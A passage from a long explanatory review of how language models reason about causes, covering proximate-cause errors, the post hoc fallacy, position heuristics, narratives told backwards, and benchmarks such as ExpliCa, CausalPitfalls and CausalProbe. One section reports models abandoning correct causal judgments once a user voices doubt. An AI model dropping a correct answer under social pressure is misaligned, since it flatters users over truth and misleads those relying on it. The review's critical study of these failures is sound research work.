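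The small model probably did not reason better about causes. The training and development questions cover the same 36 topics, so it could learn which sentences count as causes of which events in the answer key. On the 24 new topics of the test set, it scored only 0.73. If Sun and colleagues kept the development questions out of its training, its result on them suggests that many of the 42 answers follow a consistent convention and are not annotator errors. The team gave the large models no worked examples from which to learn that convention.

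### Errors in the other direction

If the models had a general bias towards single, nearby causes, the opposite errors should be rare. Several AER results suggest that they are fairly common.

In the pilot by Cao and colleagues, background conditions misled the models more easily when they read the full documents than when they read a summary. This is nearly the reverse of proximate cause preference. The pilot's models were older than most of the 14, and the organisers used a different prompt, so either could explain the difference.

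Zhou and colleagues found over-selection, the opposite of under-selection. They call it a "pathology" of language models, which they say ignore the documents and choose wrong options that fit their general knowledge. For their system, they further trained a version of Qwen2.5 with 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training) on the task. To make it more cautious, they reduced the randomness of its answers and took a majority vote over nine attempts. The system scored 0.802 on the test set.

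Two teams working on the same task named opposite errors as the main problem. Karafyllis and colleagues tested a Qwen model of the same size, Qwen3-32B, but it was a newer version without the extra training, and they used a different prompt. The comparison shows that the direction of the error can vary, but it cannot separate the effects of the model, the training and the prompt.

The contrast is also smaller than it appears from the counts. The 52 over-selections that Karafyllis and colleagues report cannot include every answer with a wrong option. Qwen3-32B scored 0.611, so it lost about 156 marks. Partial answers lost half a mark each and were possible on only 190 questions, so they account for at most 95 of those marks. The model must therefore have scored zero on at least 61 questions, and an answer scores zero only if it contains a wrong option or is unusable. The 52 are presumably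 answers that included every right option and added a wrong one.

The nearest-cause pattern also has direct counterexamples. On the questions about Credit Suisse and Myanmar, nearly all the models wrongly chose the more distant cause. The count of 42 includes neither of these questions, nor the one about Taliban fighters in Kabul, which Karafyllis and colleagues use as their leading example of the bias. Each of the three has a single right option, which at least one model chose. Since the errors on 38 of the 42 questions are omissions, the Karafyllis tally mostly records which causes the models left out. It provides little evidence of how a model chooses between a near cause and a distant one.

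### A sample made of failures

Karafyllis and colleagues sorted only questions that every model had failed to match, so it is hard to tell what the failures have in common that the successes lack.

The team found incomplete causal chains in 18 of the 42 failures, or 43%. This is evidence that chains are difficult for models only if chains are rarer among the questions that models got right. If 40% of all AER questions with several right answers involved a chain, about 40% of the failures would too, even if chains caused no difficulty. At least 148 questions with several right answers had an exact match from some model, but the team did not sort those by whether they involved a chain.

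The choice of questions also exaggerates the models' tendency to choose too few options. On the 42 failures, the models chose an average of 1.2 options when 2.4 were right, which Karafyllis and colleagues describe as a 51% reduction in the number of causes. But questions with more right options are harder to match exactly, so the hardest questions were bound to have more of them. Questions in the training and development sets have an average of 1.57 right options, and a model that chose 1.2 on every question would fall about 24% short of that.

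The groups are not clearly separate either. The five Brexit questions, which the team sorted under proximate cause preference, also fit its description of an incomplete chain, since the referendum led to the vote and the vote led to everything else. Moving them would raise the incomplete chain count from 18 to 23 and lower the proximate cause count from 11 to 6. The Beirut question could move as well, because the explosion caused the damage to medical infrastructure. The only thing nearly all the failures share is that the models stopped at one cause.

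### The studies cited in support

Karafyllis and colleagues cite earlier research for each pattern. For two of the patterns, the research concerns something else.

They support the preference for near causes by citing *LLMs Are Prone to Fallacies in Causal Inference*, in which Joshi, Saparov and colleagues (2024) trained versions of Meta's Llama 2 on sentences about invented events. The models inferred that the event that came first, either in the sentence or in time, caused the other. The experiment did not test whether models prefer a nearer cause to a more distant one. Joshi and colleagues left out pairs in which one event caused the other through intermediate steps, because telling direct causes from indirect ones is difficult.

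If anything, their finding predicts a different error. A model that mistakes order in time for causation should accept every earlier event as a cause. In the Kabul question, it would choose both Ghani's flight and the US withdrawal, which began weeks before.

The citation for salience bias is *Benchmarking Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models as Evaluators* (2023), in which Koo, Lee and colleagues asked language models to choose the better of two answers written by other models. They reported a "salience bias", but defined it as a preference for answers based on their length. The experiment did not involve dramatic events or causes. *Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models* (2024), which used the same test on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, calls this effect "verbosity bias", which is clearer.

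Option length probably doesn't explain the AER errors. The options average about 13 words in each of the four positions, although Karafyllis and colleagues don't compare the lengths of right and wrong options. Without the citation, their evidence for salience bias comes from nine questions in their own study.

### An experiment to separate the explanations

Running the same questions under three prompts could test most of these explanations. Only the prompt would change. A neutral prompt would ask only for every option that directly caused the event. A sufficiency prompt would keep the wording that Karafyllis and colleagues used, and a necessity prompt would ask whether the event could have happened without each option.

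*CogBias* (2026), a set of tests for cognitive biases in language models, uses a similar method. Each item has two versions, one with the feature meant to trigger the bias and one without it, so any difference can be attributed to that feature. To test for salience bias in the same way, one version of the Beirut question could say that the explosion "damaged medical infrastructure" and another that it "left hospitals in ruins".

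The researchers would need to sort all the questions with several right answers, including those that models answered correctly. Two people should do this independently, without seeing the models' answers, and report how often they agree. The researchers should count omitted causes and wrongly added ones separately, because the competition's scores combine them. It would also help to count each event once, since the 2,219 training and development questions ask about only 376 events.

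If the instructions caused the omissions, the models would name more causes under the neutral prompt. Under the necessity prompt, they would add the referendum and the US withdrawal, but probably not the damage to Lebanon's medical infrastructure, since the prime minister would probably have resigned without it. They would also start choosing wrong options such as the cooling water at Fukushima.

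If the models themselves prefer single causes, they would name only one under all three prompts. The Brexit questions would test this particularly well because nobody could vote to leave without a referendum. If a model still omitted the referendum when asked about necessity, the instructions could not explain the omission.

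## Taking order in time or in the text for causation

The post hoc fallacy (from the Latin *post hoc, ergo propter hoc*, "after this, therefore because of this") is the mistake of concluding that one event caused another because it came first. The low reservoir in the wildfire example could lead to this mistake, because the water dropped before the fire, but the dry summer caused both.

The position heuristic is a cruder rule: whatever the text mentions first is the cause. The two rules usually give the same answer, because writers tend to describe events in the order they happened. They give different answers when a writer changes the order of mention but not the facts:

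| Sentence | Conclusion by the position heuristic | Conclusion by the post hoc fallacy |
|---|---|---|
| "The low water preceded the fire." | The low water caused the fire | The low water caused the fire |
| "The fire followed the low water." | The fire caused the low water | The low water caused the fire |

Order in time is still useful evidence. A cause cannot come after its effect, so either sentence is enough to show that the fire did not lower the water, though neither shows that the low water caused the fire.

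### A hundred invented events

Asking a model whether smoking causes cancer shows little about how it reasons, because its training text gives the answer many times. Joshi and colleagues therefore used invented events. A program drew a causal graph of 100 numbered events and sorted them into 12 groups ordered in time, so that every cause came before its effects. It then wrote 40,000 short scenarios made up of statements such as "event40 happened before event28", none of which mentioned causes.

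The researchers fine-tuned Llama 2 (continued its training) on 36,000 of the scenarios and kept the rest for validation. They then tested whether the model had concluded, for each pair of events X and Y, that X causes Y, Y causes X, or neither causes the other. They took sentences that expressed each answer, such as "event1 can cause event2", and measured the probability that the model gave to the final event number. They averaged over several wordings and counted the most probable answer as the model's choice. Random guessing would pick each answer a third of the time.

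In every tested pair, X was a direct cause of Y in the hidden graph. The reported percentages fit a test of 108 pairs.

The sentences always mentioned X first in one version of the training data ("X preceded Y") and Y first in another ("Y followed X"). The table shows how often the smallest model, with 7 billion parameters, concluded that X causes Y.

| Training sentences | Test wording "X causes Y" | Test wording "Y is caused by X" |
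|---|---|---|
| "X preceded Y" | 92.59% | 1.85% |
| "Y followed X" | 0% | 100% |

The model chose X as the cause only when the test sentence mentioned the events in the same order as the training sentences. When the order was reversed, a model trained on "X preceded Y" almost always preferred "X is caused by Y". It had learned which event number comes first in a sentence and nothing about time.

The model may not have learned anything about causes either. The pattern was the same when neutral phrases such as "X is related to Y" replaced the causal wording (98.14% in the trained order and 0.92% in the other). The test measures only the probability of the last event number. If a model has often read "event2" after "event1", it will give "event2" a high probability after almost any sentence that starts with "event1". The result resembles the "reversal curse", in which models trained on "A is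 B" fail to learn that B is A.

Joshi and colleagues suspect that models learn the same habit from ordinary text. They searched the Pile, a large public collection of text, for 40 well-known causal relations, such as smoking and cancer. They used the Pile because Llama 2's training data is not public. When the cause and the effect appeared within 50 characters of each other, the cause came first 60.77% of the time.

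That is weak support, because the researchers also found that the heuristic is easy to disrupt. Putting 10% of the training sentences in the other order reduced it. Ordinary text has the other order about 39% of the time, so a model trained on it should mostly avoid the extreme version in the table. Using less training data also weakened the effect. After 4,500 scenarios that always mentioned X first, the model answered that X causes Y in 53% of cases with the matching order and 35% with the reverse. The larger versions, with 13 and 70 billion parameters, also relied on position.

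Order of mention does affect models in less artificial tests. *LLM Cannot Discover Causality, and Should Be Restricted to Non-Decisional Support* (2025) found that some models did significantly worse when the text put the effect before the cause, especially if it only implied the causal link. *Failure Modes of LLMs for Causal Reasoning on Narratives* (2024) reports that models also rely on the order in which a story mentions its events.

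### From "before" to "because"

When Joshi and colleagues mixed sentences such as "X preceded Y" and "Y followed X" in the training data, the models could no longer rely on position and began to use information about time. In 76.85% of cases, the smallest model correctly concluded that the later event did not cause the earlier one. Guessing would be correct in 50%.

But the models also concluded that the earlier event caused the later one, which is the post hoc fallacy. Models of all three sizes did this more often than the one-third rate expected from guessing, and the rate rose as model size increased from 7 billion to 70 billion parameters.

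One third is a low baseline, however. A model that understands that Y cannot have caused X, but has no idea whether X caused Y, would guess between the two remaining answers and choose "X causes Y" half the time without committing any fallacy. A second version of the test, which offered only "X causes Y" and "X does not cause Y", is more convincing. The smallest model chose "X causes Y" in 71.29% of cases, or about 77 of the 108 pairs, when guessing would give 54.

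These conclusions were all true, because X did cause Y in every tested pair, but the models were mistaken to draw them from training text that did not justify them. The researchers did not test the models trained only on time order with pairs of events that happened in sequence but had no causal connection, so the experiment does not show how often the habit leads to false beliefs.

The training text may also have contained some legitimate evidence for the causal answer. The program built each scenario from causal chains, so causally linked events would tend to appear together more often than unlinked ones. If larger models were better at noticing this, that could partly explain why they chose the causal answer more often.

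More training reduced the fallacy. The researchers added explicit causal statements to the scenarios, such as "event10 can cause event12" and "event6 does not cause event8", alongside the statements about time. When they tested the model on cause-and-effect pairs for which it had seen no explicit statement, it now chose "no causal relation" more often than "X causes Y".

The model had learned that an event is not a cause just because it came first. But the text did not support the answer "no causal relation" either, and for these pairs that answer was false. The right answer was that the order in time does not show whether one event caused the other, but the test did not include that option.

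The models learned much less from counterfactuals, which are statements about what would have happened otherwise. Counterfactuals should be better evidence of causation than order in time, since they amount to the but-for test. In one training example, event3 has a single cause and event48 does not happen. The question is whether event3 still happens, and the answer is yes. When the statements implied that X caused Y, the smallest model reached that conclusion in 28.70% of cases, slightly less often than it would have by guessing. When they implied that X did not cause Y, it was right 53.5% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Larger models did better only on the cases where X did not cause Y.

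In the version with two answers, the smallest model inferred causation more often from order in time (71.29%) than from counterfactuals (54.62%), even though order in time is weaker evidence. The wording may partly explain this, because each counterfactual sentence contains two conditions, a question and a one-word answer, whereas "X preceded Y" is easy to parse.

### "Then" and "so"

The Llama models had to answer from what they learned in training, but people more often give a model a text and ask about it. *ExpliCa* (Miliani, Auriemma and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to that. The researchers wrote or adapted 600 pairs of short sentences, such as "The coffee was bitter" and "The child spit the coffee out". They joined each pair with "then", "after", "so" or "because", in both orders, which made 4,800 items. Fifteen native English speakers rated how acceptable each item was, and the word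 with the highest average rating became the right answer.

The researchers tested seven models, including GPT-4o and small open models from Google, Meta and Alibaba. None reached an accuracy of 0.80, and the best, GPT-4o, averaged 0.72 in its best setup. Most models did best when the cause came first and the right word was "so". They did worse when the effect came first and the right word was "because", which suggests that order of mention mattered. They also did worse when the right word was "then", often choosing "so" instead.

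Some errors that look like the post hoc fallacy, where a model chooses "so" instead of "then", may be differences of taste. Many pairs allow both words; for example, "The coffee was bitter, then the child spit the coffee out" is a reasonable sentence. If people rated "then" only slightly above "so", a model that chose "so" made only a small mistake.

The open models also scored higher when the researchers checked which of the four joined sentences each model gave the highest probability, instead of asking it for an answer. They averaged 0.63 by this measure, while their best average when answering questions was 0.43. The models had learned more about the difference between "then" and "so" than their replies showed.

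### Medicines that make no difference

Another way to test whether a model infers false causes is to give it data in which the supposed cause makes no difference. Psychologists have long done this with people, using a contingency judgment task. Participants see a series of patients, some of whom took a medicine and some of whom recovered, and then rate how well the medicine works.

The standard measure of the relationship is ΔP ("delta P"), the difference that the cause makes to the probability of the effect:

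ΔP = P(effect given cause) − P(effect given no cause)

Carro, Gauna Selasco and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Show Biases in Causal Learning?*, give this example:

| | Recovered | Did not recover |
|---|---|---|
| Took the pill | 40 | 60 |
| Did not take the pill | 40 | 60 |

Of the 100 people who took the pill, 40 recovered, so P(effect given cause) is 0.4. Of the 100 who did not take it, 40 also recovered, so P(effect given no cause) is 0.4. ΔP is 0.4 − 0.4 = 0. If only 10 of the untreated people had recovered, ΔP would have been 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3. Someone who concluded that the pill worked by looking only at the 40 people who took it and then recovered would commit the post hoc fallacy, and would need the other rows of the table to see the mistake.

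The researchers wrote 1,000 lists of between 20 and 100 patients, all with a ΔP of zero. The treatments included invented drugs, unnamed ones such as "medicine A", alternative medicine, and established drugs such as paracetamol. They asked three models to rate each treatment from 0 (non-effective) to 100 (totally effective), with 50 meaning "quite effective". They counted any answer above 0 as an illusion of causality.

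Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) ran each list ten times in *Do Large Language Models Show Biases in Causal Learning?*, a follow-up to a paper with the same main title.

| Model | Average rating, 2024 | Answers of 0, 2024 | Average rating, 2025 | Answers of 0, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 75.21 | 0% | 75.74 | 0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 43.46 | 12.1% | 40.54 | 4.6% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 33.75 | 28.5% | 33.07 | 20.5% |

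The two studies are not independent. The 2025 one also reports a run at the models' default settings, and its averages match the 2024 figures to the second decimal place. (It also gives identical figures for the ten runs and for a separate run with randomness turned off, which is probably a copying mistake.)

GPT-4o mini never gave the correct answer, and its average of 75 is too high to dismiss as noise. The other two models are harder to judge because the task pushes answers upwards. The scale has no negative numbers, so any variation around zero raises the average. An uncertain model may choose 50, the middle of the scale, which means "quite effective". The prompt also told models to reply with only a number, so they could not write out a count of up to 100 patients before answering.

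Some nonzero answers are also defensible. In one list of 32 patients printed in the 2025 study, 13 of the 26 who took the medicine recovered, as did 3 of the 6 who did not, so ΔP is 0.5 − 0.5 = 0. (The study's summary table gives 13 of 16 in both groups, which also makes ΔP zero.) But only six patients went untreated, and three recoveries out of six would be unsurprising if the true rate were anywhere between about 12% and 88%. For paracetamol and fever, a sensible doctor would trust decades of evidence over such a list.

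Prior knowledge cannot explain the whole result, though, because the models rated invented and unnamed treatments at least as highly as real ones. The models may also have assumed that the treated and untreated patients differed. ΔP measures a medicine's effect only if the two groups are otherwise alike, and the prompts did not explain who received the treatment. If doctors gave it to the sickest patients, equal recovery rates would suggest that it works. In one experiment in *Mental Models of Causal Structure in Economics and Psychology* (2026), human participants spontaneously supposed that the untreated patients had stronger immunity or milder illness. Since the models gave only numbers, we cannot tell whether they made a similar assumption or failed to count the cases.

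The order of the list could also affect the ratings. The 32-patient example begins with 13 patients in a row who took the medicine and recovered. Carro and colleagues suggest testing whether such an opening raises the ratings, an effect that would be related to the position heuristic.

In one of the 2024 study's two other tasks, the models wrote headlines for 1,000 abstracts about meaningless correlations, such as one between air quality in Hilo, Hawaii, and interest in avocado toast. When prompted to act as a journalist, GPT-4o mini claimed or suggested causation in 35.4% of its headlines, Gemini in 28.9% and Claude in 17.5%. An earlier study found a similar rate, 22%, in press releases written by people. The task is close to something people use models for.

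In the other task, the outcome began before its supposed cause. The prompt stated a superstition, such as that breaking a mirror brings seven years of bad luck, and quoted a believer whose bad luck had started before the mirror broke. The models then rated how likely the outcome was, given the cause. GPT-4o mini's average was 57.01, Claude's 27.25 and Gemini's 13.68. Carro and colleagues conclude that the models mostly overlooked the clue about time. However, the rating covers only the first half of the ΔP formula. People have bad luck whether or not they break mirrors, so a rating above zero doesn't imply that the mirror caused the bad luck.

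Clearer cases of ignoring time occur when models diagnose computer failures. *Stalled, Biased, and Confused* (2026) gives the example of a model that attributes memory problems that began at 12:15 to a backup that started at 12:20.

### From correlation to cause

Sometimes a reader has no information about time and has to infer causes from how things vary together. *Causality for Natural Language Processing* (2025) describes Corr2Cause, a benchmark of more than 200,000 questions that tests this kind of inference. Each question lists which variables are correlated and which are independent, and proposes a causal claim. The claim is valid only if it holds in every causal graph that fits the list.

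If A and B are correlated and nothing else is known, it does not follow that A causes B, because B might cause A. But if A and C are each correlated with B and not with each other, and no other variables are involved, the only causal graph that fits is the collider A → B ← C, so it does follow that A causes B.

Early models did badly on the benchmark, which researchers score with F1, a measure that combines the share of accepted claims that are valid with the share of valid claims that the model accepts. Random answers score about 20 out of 100, and GPT-4 scored 29. Some older language models answered "no causation" every time, according to *Structured Thinking Matters* (2025), while Alpaca-7B accepted nearly every claim.

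Reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer, did much better. *Causal Reasoning in Pieces* (Kadziolka and Salehkaleybar, 2025) reported scores of 65 for DeepSeek-R1 and 66 for OpenAI's o3-mini with a single prompt. Splitting the problem into four prompts (find the linked pairs, find the colliders, work out the other arrows, check the claim) raised the scores to 80 and 84. Part of the gain over GPT-4 may come from the instructions, since even the single prompt explained the standard procedure for solving such problems. Still, language models no longer always fail to get from correlation to cause.

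### Newer models and the opposite mistake

None of the tests of time order or of ineffective medicines used a reasoning model. Miliani and colleagues left reasoning models out mainly because of the cost. No one appears to have published a repeat of the Llama 2 experiment, *ExpliCa* or the medicine ratings on a model released in 2026. But *Contextual Causality with Large Language Models*, a survey from September 2026, still names *ExpliCa* as the test for distinguishing time order from causation. The results therefore show mistakes that models from 2023 and 2024 made, and it is unclear whether current models make them.

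*CausalT5k* (Geng, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 5,147 cases, lists the post hoc fallacy as one of ten traps, separate from reverse causation and hidden common causes. It also includes valid causal claims, so a model cannot score well by rejecting every claim.

Chang (2026), in *Diagnosing and Mitigating Sycophancy and Skepticism in LLM Causal Judgment*, tested five models, the newest being GPT-5.2, on a 454-case subset. In the simplest part of the test, models said yes or no to a causal claim. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-5.2 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rejected every unsupported claim, and Claude 3.5 Haiku rejected 96%. This is indirect evidence about the post hoc fallacy, because the subset mixes many kinds of trap and has no separate category for it. But even GPT-3.5 did well, which suggests that how the question is asked matters as much as the age of the model. Models may be more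 cautious when asked directly whether a claim is justified than when asked to rate a medicine.

Some models rejected many valid causal claims. Claude 3.5 Sonnet accepted only 60% of them and Claude 3.5 Haiku 40%, while GPT-5.2 accepted 90%. In one case, a match was struck, friction created heat and the sulfur ignited. Haiku rejected the claim that striking the match caused it to light, on the grounds that oxygen and the absence of wind were also necessary. It applied the same standard of sufficiency that the AER winners put in their prompt.

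The models also gave up some of their correct rejections when challenged. In a harder part of the test, the user told the model after every answer that they suspected it was wrong. GPT-5.2 then abandoned 12.7% of its correct judgments, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet abandoned 75.2%.

One of Chang's examples is very close to a pure test of the post hoc fallacy. Bob presses a red button and a machine beeps. Asked whether the machine would have stayed silent if Bob had not pressed the button, GPT-5.2 answered that it depends on whether the button is the only trigger. Chang presents this as a failure in which the model hedges when it should commit. Yet according to Chang's own answer key for a nearly identical story, in which Alice presses a button and a light turns on, the question cannot be settled without more information. By that key GPT-5.2 was right, since it knew only that the beep came after the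 press.

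## Causal stories told backwards or against common knowledge

In the tests of time order, models had to guess at causes because the texts gave only the sequence of events. Stories that state their causes should be easier. If a text states that a drought led to a fire, the reader needs no background knowledge to tell that the drought caused it. *Failure Modes of LLMs for Causal Reasoning on Narratives* (2024, revised 2025), by Khurram Yamin, Shantanu Gupta and three colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University, tested models on such stories.

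The models did worse when a story mentioned effects before causes. They also tended to answer from parametric knowledge, which is what they learned in training, rather than from the story.

### Stories with a known answer

Yamin and colleagues produced about 2,500 short stories, starting each one from a causal chain and turning each link into a sentence or two, so they knew the right answers in advance. Some chains joined random events that a language model had listed. Others came from CauseNet, a large collection of causal claims from Wikipedia and other web pages. For the CauseNet chains, the researchers either had GPT-4o write the sentences or reused sentences from the web pages.

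The stories were told both forwards and backwards. One backwards story, for the chain film festival → food truck rally → trampoline park party, opens with guests bouncing under neon lights at the party. The party was "made possible by the success of the food truck rally" earlier that day. The film festival comes last, described as having "set the stage for the rest of the events".

The researchers then asked GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 8B (a small open model from Meta) whether one event in a story had caused another, directly or indirectly.

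To check that the stories were clear, the researchers read a sample without seeing the chains and recovered the right order from 98 of 100 stories. In the first version, the figure was 47 of 50. The researchers had designed the experiment and knew what kind of answer to look for, so other people might do slightly worse, but the stories are not hard to follow.

### Why backwards and longer stories are harder

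In the first version, GPT-4 did fairly well on forwards stories about random events, but on backwards stories its answers were close to random guessing, no matter how short the chain was. Claude 3.5 Sonnet also did far better on forwards stories.

Yamin and colleagues blame the position heuristic, which the fine-tuned Llama 2 models also showed. This heuristic implies that the party in the story above caused the rally, although the text states the opposite.

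Accuracy also fell as the chains grew, except on backwards stories about random events, where it had no room to fall. Yamin and colleagues point to earlier evidence that models make poor use of information in the middle of a long text, but these stories are only a few sentences long. The growing share of event pairs that no single sentence connects may explain more. A chain of 4 events contains 6 cause-effect pairs, and 3 of them are neighbours that a single sentence connects. A chain of 12 events contains 66 pairs, and only 11 are neighbours. Most questions about a long story therefore require the model to join several links. If the story runs backwards, the model also has to join them in the opposite order to the one it read.

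Events far apart in a chain are also less likely to look like cause and effect to someone who hasn't read the story. For example, one CauseNet chain runs from streambank erosion to higher prices. Each step may be sensible, but few people would say that streambank erosion generally raises prices.

The quality of the longer stories may matter too. In its backwards story for the chain bankruptcy → bad credit → rejection → anger, GPT-4o wrote three times that the sting of rejection "ignited a fire within her".

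### When the story contradicts what the model knows

To measure the effect of parametric knowledge, the researchers first asked each model whether one event typically causes the other, without giving it a story. In the revised version, they also asked whether such an effect would be unusual. If the model rejected a link in the story, they counted the pair as a conflict. In the first version, about 39% of the CauseNet pairs were conflicts.

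The table shows accuracy on the stories built from web sentences. For the last column, the model wrote out the causal chain and the researchers took the answer from it.

| Model | Story conflicts with the model's knowledge? | Direct question | Answer read off the chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | No | 90.9% | 97.9% |
| GPT-4o | Yes | 52.1% | 93.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | No | 81.6% | 95.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Yes | 48.8% | 93.2% |

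GPT-4o scored near 50% on the conflicting pairs, where parametric knowledge gives the wrong answer. It seems to have followed the story about half the time and its own knowledge the other half, and it probably wasn't guessing. A model that always answered from parametric knowledge would score close to zero on these pairs.

The prompts described the stories as hypothetical. A separate test used stories about invented events, including chains in which a disease led to longer lives. Its prompts included explicit instructions to ignore outside information and accept illogical relationships, but the models often answered "no". One wrote in its reasoning that the story showed the relationship, but that "it is not logical and counter-intuitive".

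That example suggests why step-by-step reasoning is a weak defence. It gives the model more opportunity to use the story, but also more opportunity to bring in prior knowledge that contradicts it. For Llama 3.1 8B, step-by-step reasoning raised accuracy on the conflicting pairs from 48.8% to 49.9%. The first version of the paper reports larger gains for GPT-4o, as the next table shows, so its abstract overstates the problem by calling the method "ineffective". But on stories told backwards that conflict with common knowledge, GPT-4o still reached only 49.4% with step-by-step reasoning.

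Some of these apparent mistakes may be correct answers. The backwards web-sentence story for the bankruptcy chain opens with a sentence about bullies whose anger comes from rejection, then continues with sentences about lenders who reject applicants with bad credit. Under the answer key, bankruptcy causes anger in this story, and a model that disagrees has ignored the text. But a careful reader would also disagree, because the story describes two different kinds of rejection.

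The stories that GPT-4o wrote itself are more coherent, and conflict with common knowledge lowered accuracy less on them. In the first version, accuracy on forwards stories fell from 97.9% to 65.5% when GPT-4o had written the sentences, and from 95.5% to 48.0% when they came from web pages. Clumsy splicing may therefore account for some of the effect, but accuracy still fell by 32 points on the stories GPT-4o wrote.

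### Misreading the story or ignoring it

A model could misunderstand the story, or understand it but base its answer on something else. The first version of the paper has a table that gives GPT-4o's results separately for each direction, which helps distinguish these failures. All the stories in the table use web sentences.

| Story | Direct question | Step-by-step reasoning | Answer read off the chain |
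|---|---|---|---|
| Forwards, no conflict | 95.5% | 96.1% | 87.7% |
| Forwards, conflict | 48.0% | 59.6% | 85.7% |
| Backwards, no conflict | 92.4% | 91.6% | 57.9% |
| Backwards, conflict | 27.4% | 49.4% | 53.1% |

On stories told forwards that conflicted with common knowledge, GPT-4o put 86% of the pairs in the right order when it wrote out the causal chain, but answered only 48% of the direct questions correctly. It could get the order from the text but did not use it to answer the questions.

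On backwards stories, GPT-4o put only 53% to 58% of event pairs in the right causal order, where a random arrangement would get 50%. Simply copying the order of mention would have scored zero, so the position heuristic doesn't fully explain the errors. Yet GPT-4o answered 92% of the direct questions correctly when the story did not conflict with common knowledge. Since it could barely reconstruct the causal order, it most likely knew those answers already. On a test made up only of familiar facts, this would have looked like good reading.

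The chains in the revised version were much more accurate overall, so GPT-4o's trouble with stories told backwards may be smaller than these figures suggest.

The revised version also reports that reading answers off the chain improved accuracy on backwards stories, but the improvement disappeared when the model received both the chain and the story and answered for itself. The first version reports a similar result for conflicts with common knowledge, where the chain alone did far better than the chain and the story together when the events were invented.

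The most likely explanation is that the error arises at least partly when the model answers, because the story's wording pulls the model back towards the order in which it mentions events or towards the model's own knowledge, even when the prompt includes the correct chain. Models can use a chain, since the chain and story together gave the best results on forwards stories.

This comparison calls for caution because it is between a rule and a model. When the researchers used the chain alone, they answered the questions with a fixed rule, in which every event causes all the events after it, rather than asking the model. Showing that the story harms the model's performance would require a third condition, in which the model sees the chain without the story.

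The prompt required a single chain containing every event, so the model could not say that two events were unrelated. A sceptical model would wrongly give that answer about streambank erosion and prices. Some of the jump from 52.1% to 93.2% may come from ruling out that answer rather than from closer reading. Letting the model leave events unconnected would show how much.

### Labels that outweigh the data

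Familiar wording can also outweigh numerical data in a model's answers. In *Ice Cream Doesn't Cause Drowning*, Du, Chen and colleagues (2026) simulated data about a drink and its drinkers' health. The drink was good for people in one version and harmful in the other. The researchers gave it one of two brand names, which had no effect on health, and asked three models whether the drink was good or bad for people.

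| Brand name | Effect in the data | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthPlus | Beneficial | Beneficial | Beneficial | Beneficial |
| UltraSugar | Beneficial | Harmful | Harmful | Beneficial |
| HealthPlus | Harmful | Beneficial | Beneficial | Beneficial |
| UltraSugar | Harmful | Harmful | Harmful | Beneficial |

GPT-4o and Gemini followed the name every time, so they gave opposite verdicts on the same data when the labels differed. Claude ignored the name but seems to have ignored the data too. Each model was right in two of the four cases, no better than chance.

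It's sensible for a model to give a name some weight, since a drink called UltraSugar probably contains a lot of sugar, but a model whose verdict never changes with the data is not using the data. Claude's answers may have another explanation, because in the simulation people's lifestyle and health awareness affected both whether they drank the product and how healthy they were. If healthier people drank more of it, even a harmful drink could look good in the raw figures. The table also gives only one verdict per cell, so it does not show how often each model would repeat its answer.

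People have a similar weakness. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) reports that human judgments about everyday causal scenarios shift with small, seemingly irrelevant details.

The drink is an illustration from CausalPitfalls, a benchmark of 75 questions on 75 simulated datasets. The questions cover 15 statistical traps, including Simpson's paradox, in which a trend in the whole population reverses within each subgroup. For example, a drug can seem to help patients overall while harming both the young and the old, if the young recover more often anyway and take the drug more often.

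GPT-4o marked the answers against a rubric, and its marks differed from those of human statisticians by 11% of the maximum score on average. The best of ten models, OpenAI's o4-mini, averaged 41 out of 100 working directly from the raw data and 43 when it could write and run code. Code helped much more on the traps involving misleading associations, where o4-mini rose from 41 to 62 and GPT-4.1 from 17 to 47. Some models probably resorted to plausible stories because they could not do the calculations by reading hundreds of rows.

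Scores depended heavily on hints. Each trap came in five versions. In the most explicit, the model was told which hidden factor to adjust for, and in the least explicit, it was only asked whether the treatment worked. Without code, o4-mini scored 61 on the most explicit version and 18 on the least.

Du and colleagues also gave the models real figures on research grants in the Netherlands and asked whether the data showed a bias in favour of men. Every model's answer attributed the differences to either gender bias or Simpson's paradox. The researchers concluded that the data supported neither explanation and that the differences were small enough to be chance. A famous textbook case, graduate admissions at Berkeley in 1973, combines an apparent gender bias with Simpson's paradox, so the models may have matched the question to this familiar type and reproduced the usual answer.

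### News the models had not read

If models rely on remembered causes, they should do worse on events that happened after their training. *Unveiling Causal Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Chi, Li et al., 2025) tested this with CausalProbe 2024, a set of questions that GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote from BBC and Guardian articles published between January and April 2024. Each question is about a single cause and effect. The training data of all four tested models ended in August 2023 or earlier.

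The CausalProbe paper distinguishes "level-1" causal reasoning, which retrieves known causal links, from "level-2" reasoning, which works out new ones, and claims that language models only do level-1. The table gives the models' accuracy on CausalProbe and on three earlier tests.

| Test | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 8B | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Claude 3 Opus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COPA (text from before 2011) | 75.2% | 93.7% | 94.8% | 99.1% |
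| e-CARE (text from before 2020) | 68.4% | 77.8% | 81.4% | 86.1% |
| CausalNet (written by ChatGPT) | 67.3% | 85.7% | 89.7% | 93.3% |
| CausalProbe, easy version | 61.6% | 71.5% | 73.2% | 75.8% |
| CausalProbe, hard version | 56.5% | 65.2% | 67.1% | 69.2% |

Claude 3 Opus scored 30 points lower on the hard version of CausalProbe than on COPA. Asking it to reason step by step raised its score on the hard version only from 69.2% to 70.1%.

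The drop is real, but the tests differ in more than age. Three of the four models did better on CausalNet than on the older e-CARE, although Chi and colleagues write that scores fall steadily as the texts get newer. The easy and hard versions of CausalProbe draw on the same articles, and the hard one is harder because GPT-3.5 Turbo added invented cause-effect pairs as wrong options. Question design alone therefore lowers scores by several points. A fairer comparison would build questions in the same way from news the models had already seen.

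The researchers also ran a statistical test for whether a text was in a model's training data. They take low scores as a sign that a text is new. But the score is higher when the model assigns the text a lower probability, so text from the training data should get lower scores. The publication dates are better evidence that the texts are new.

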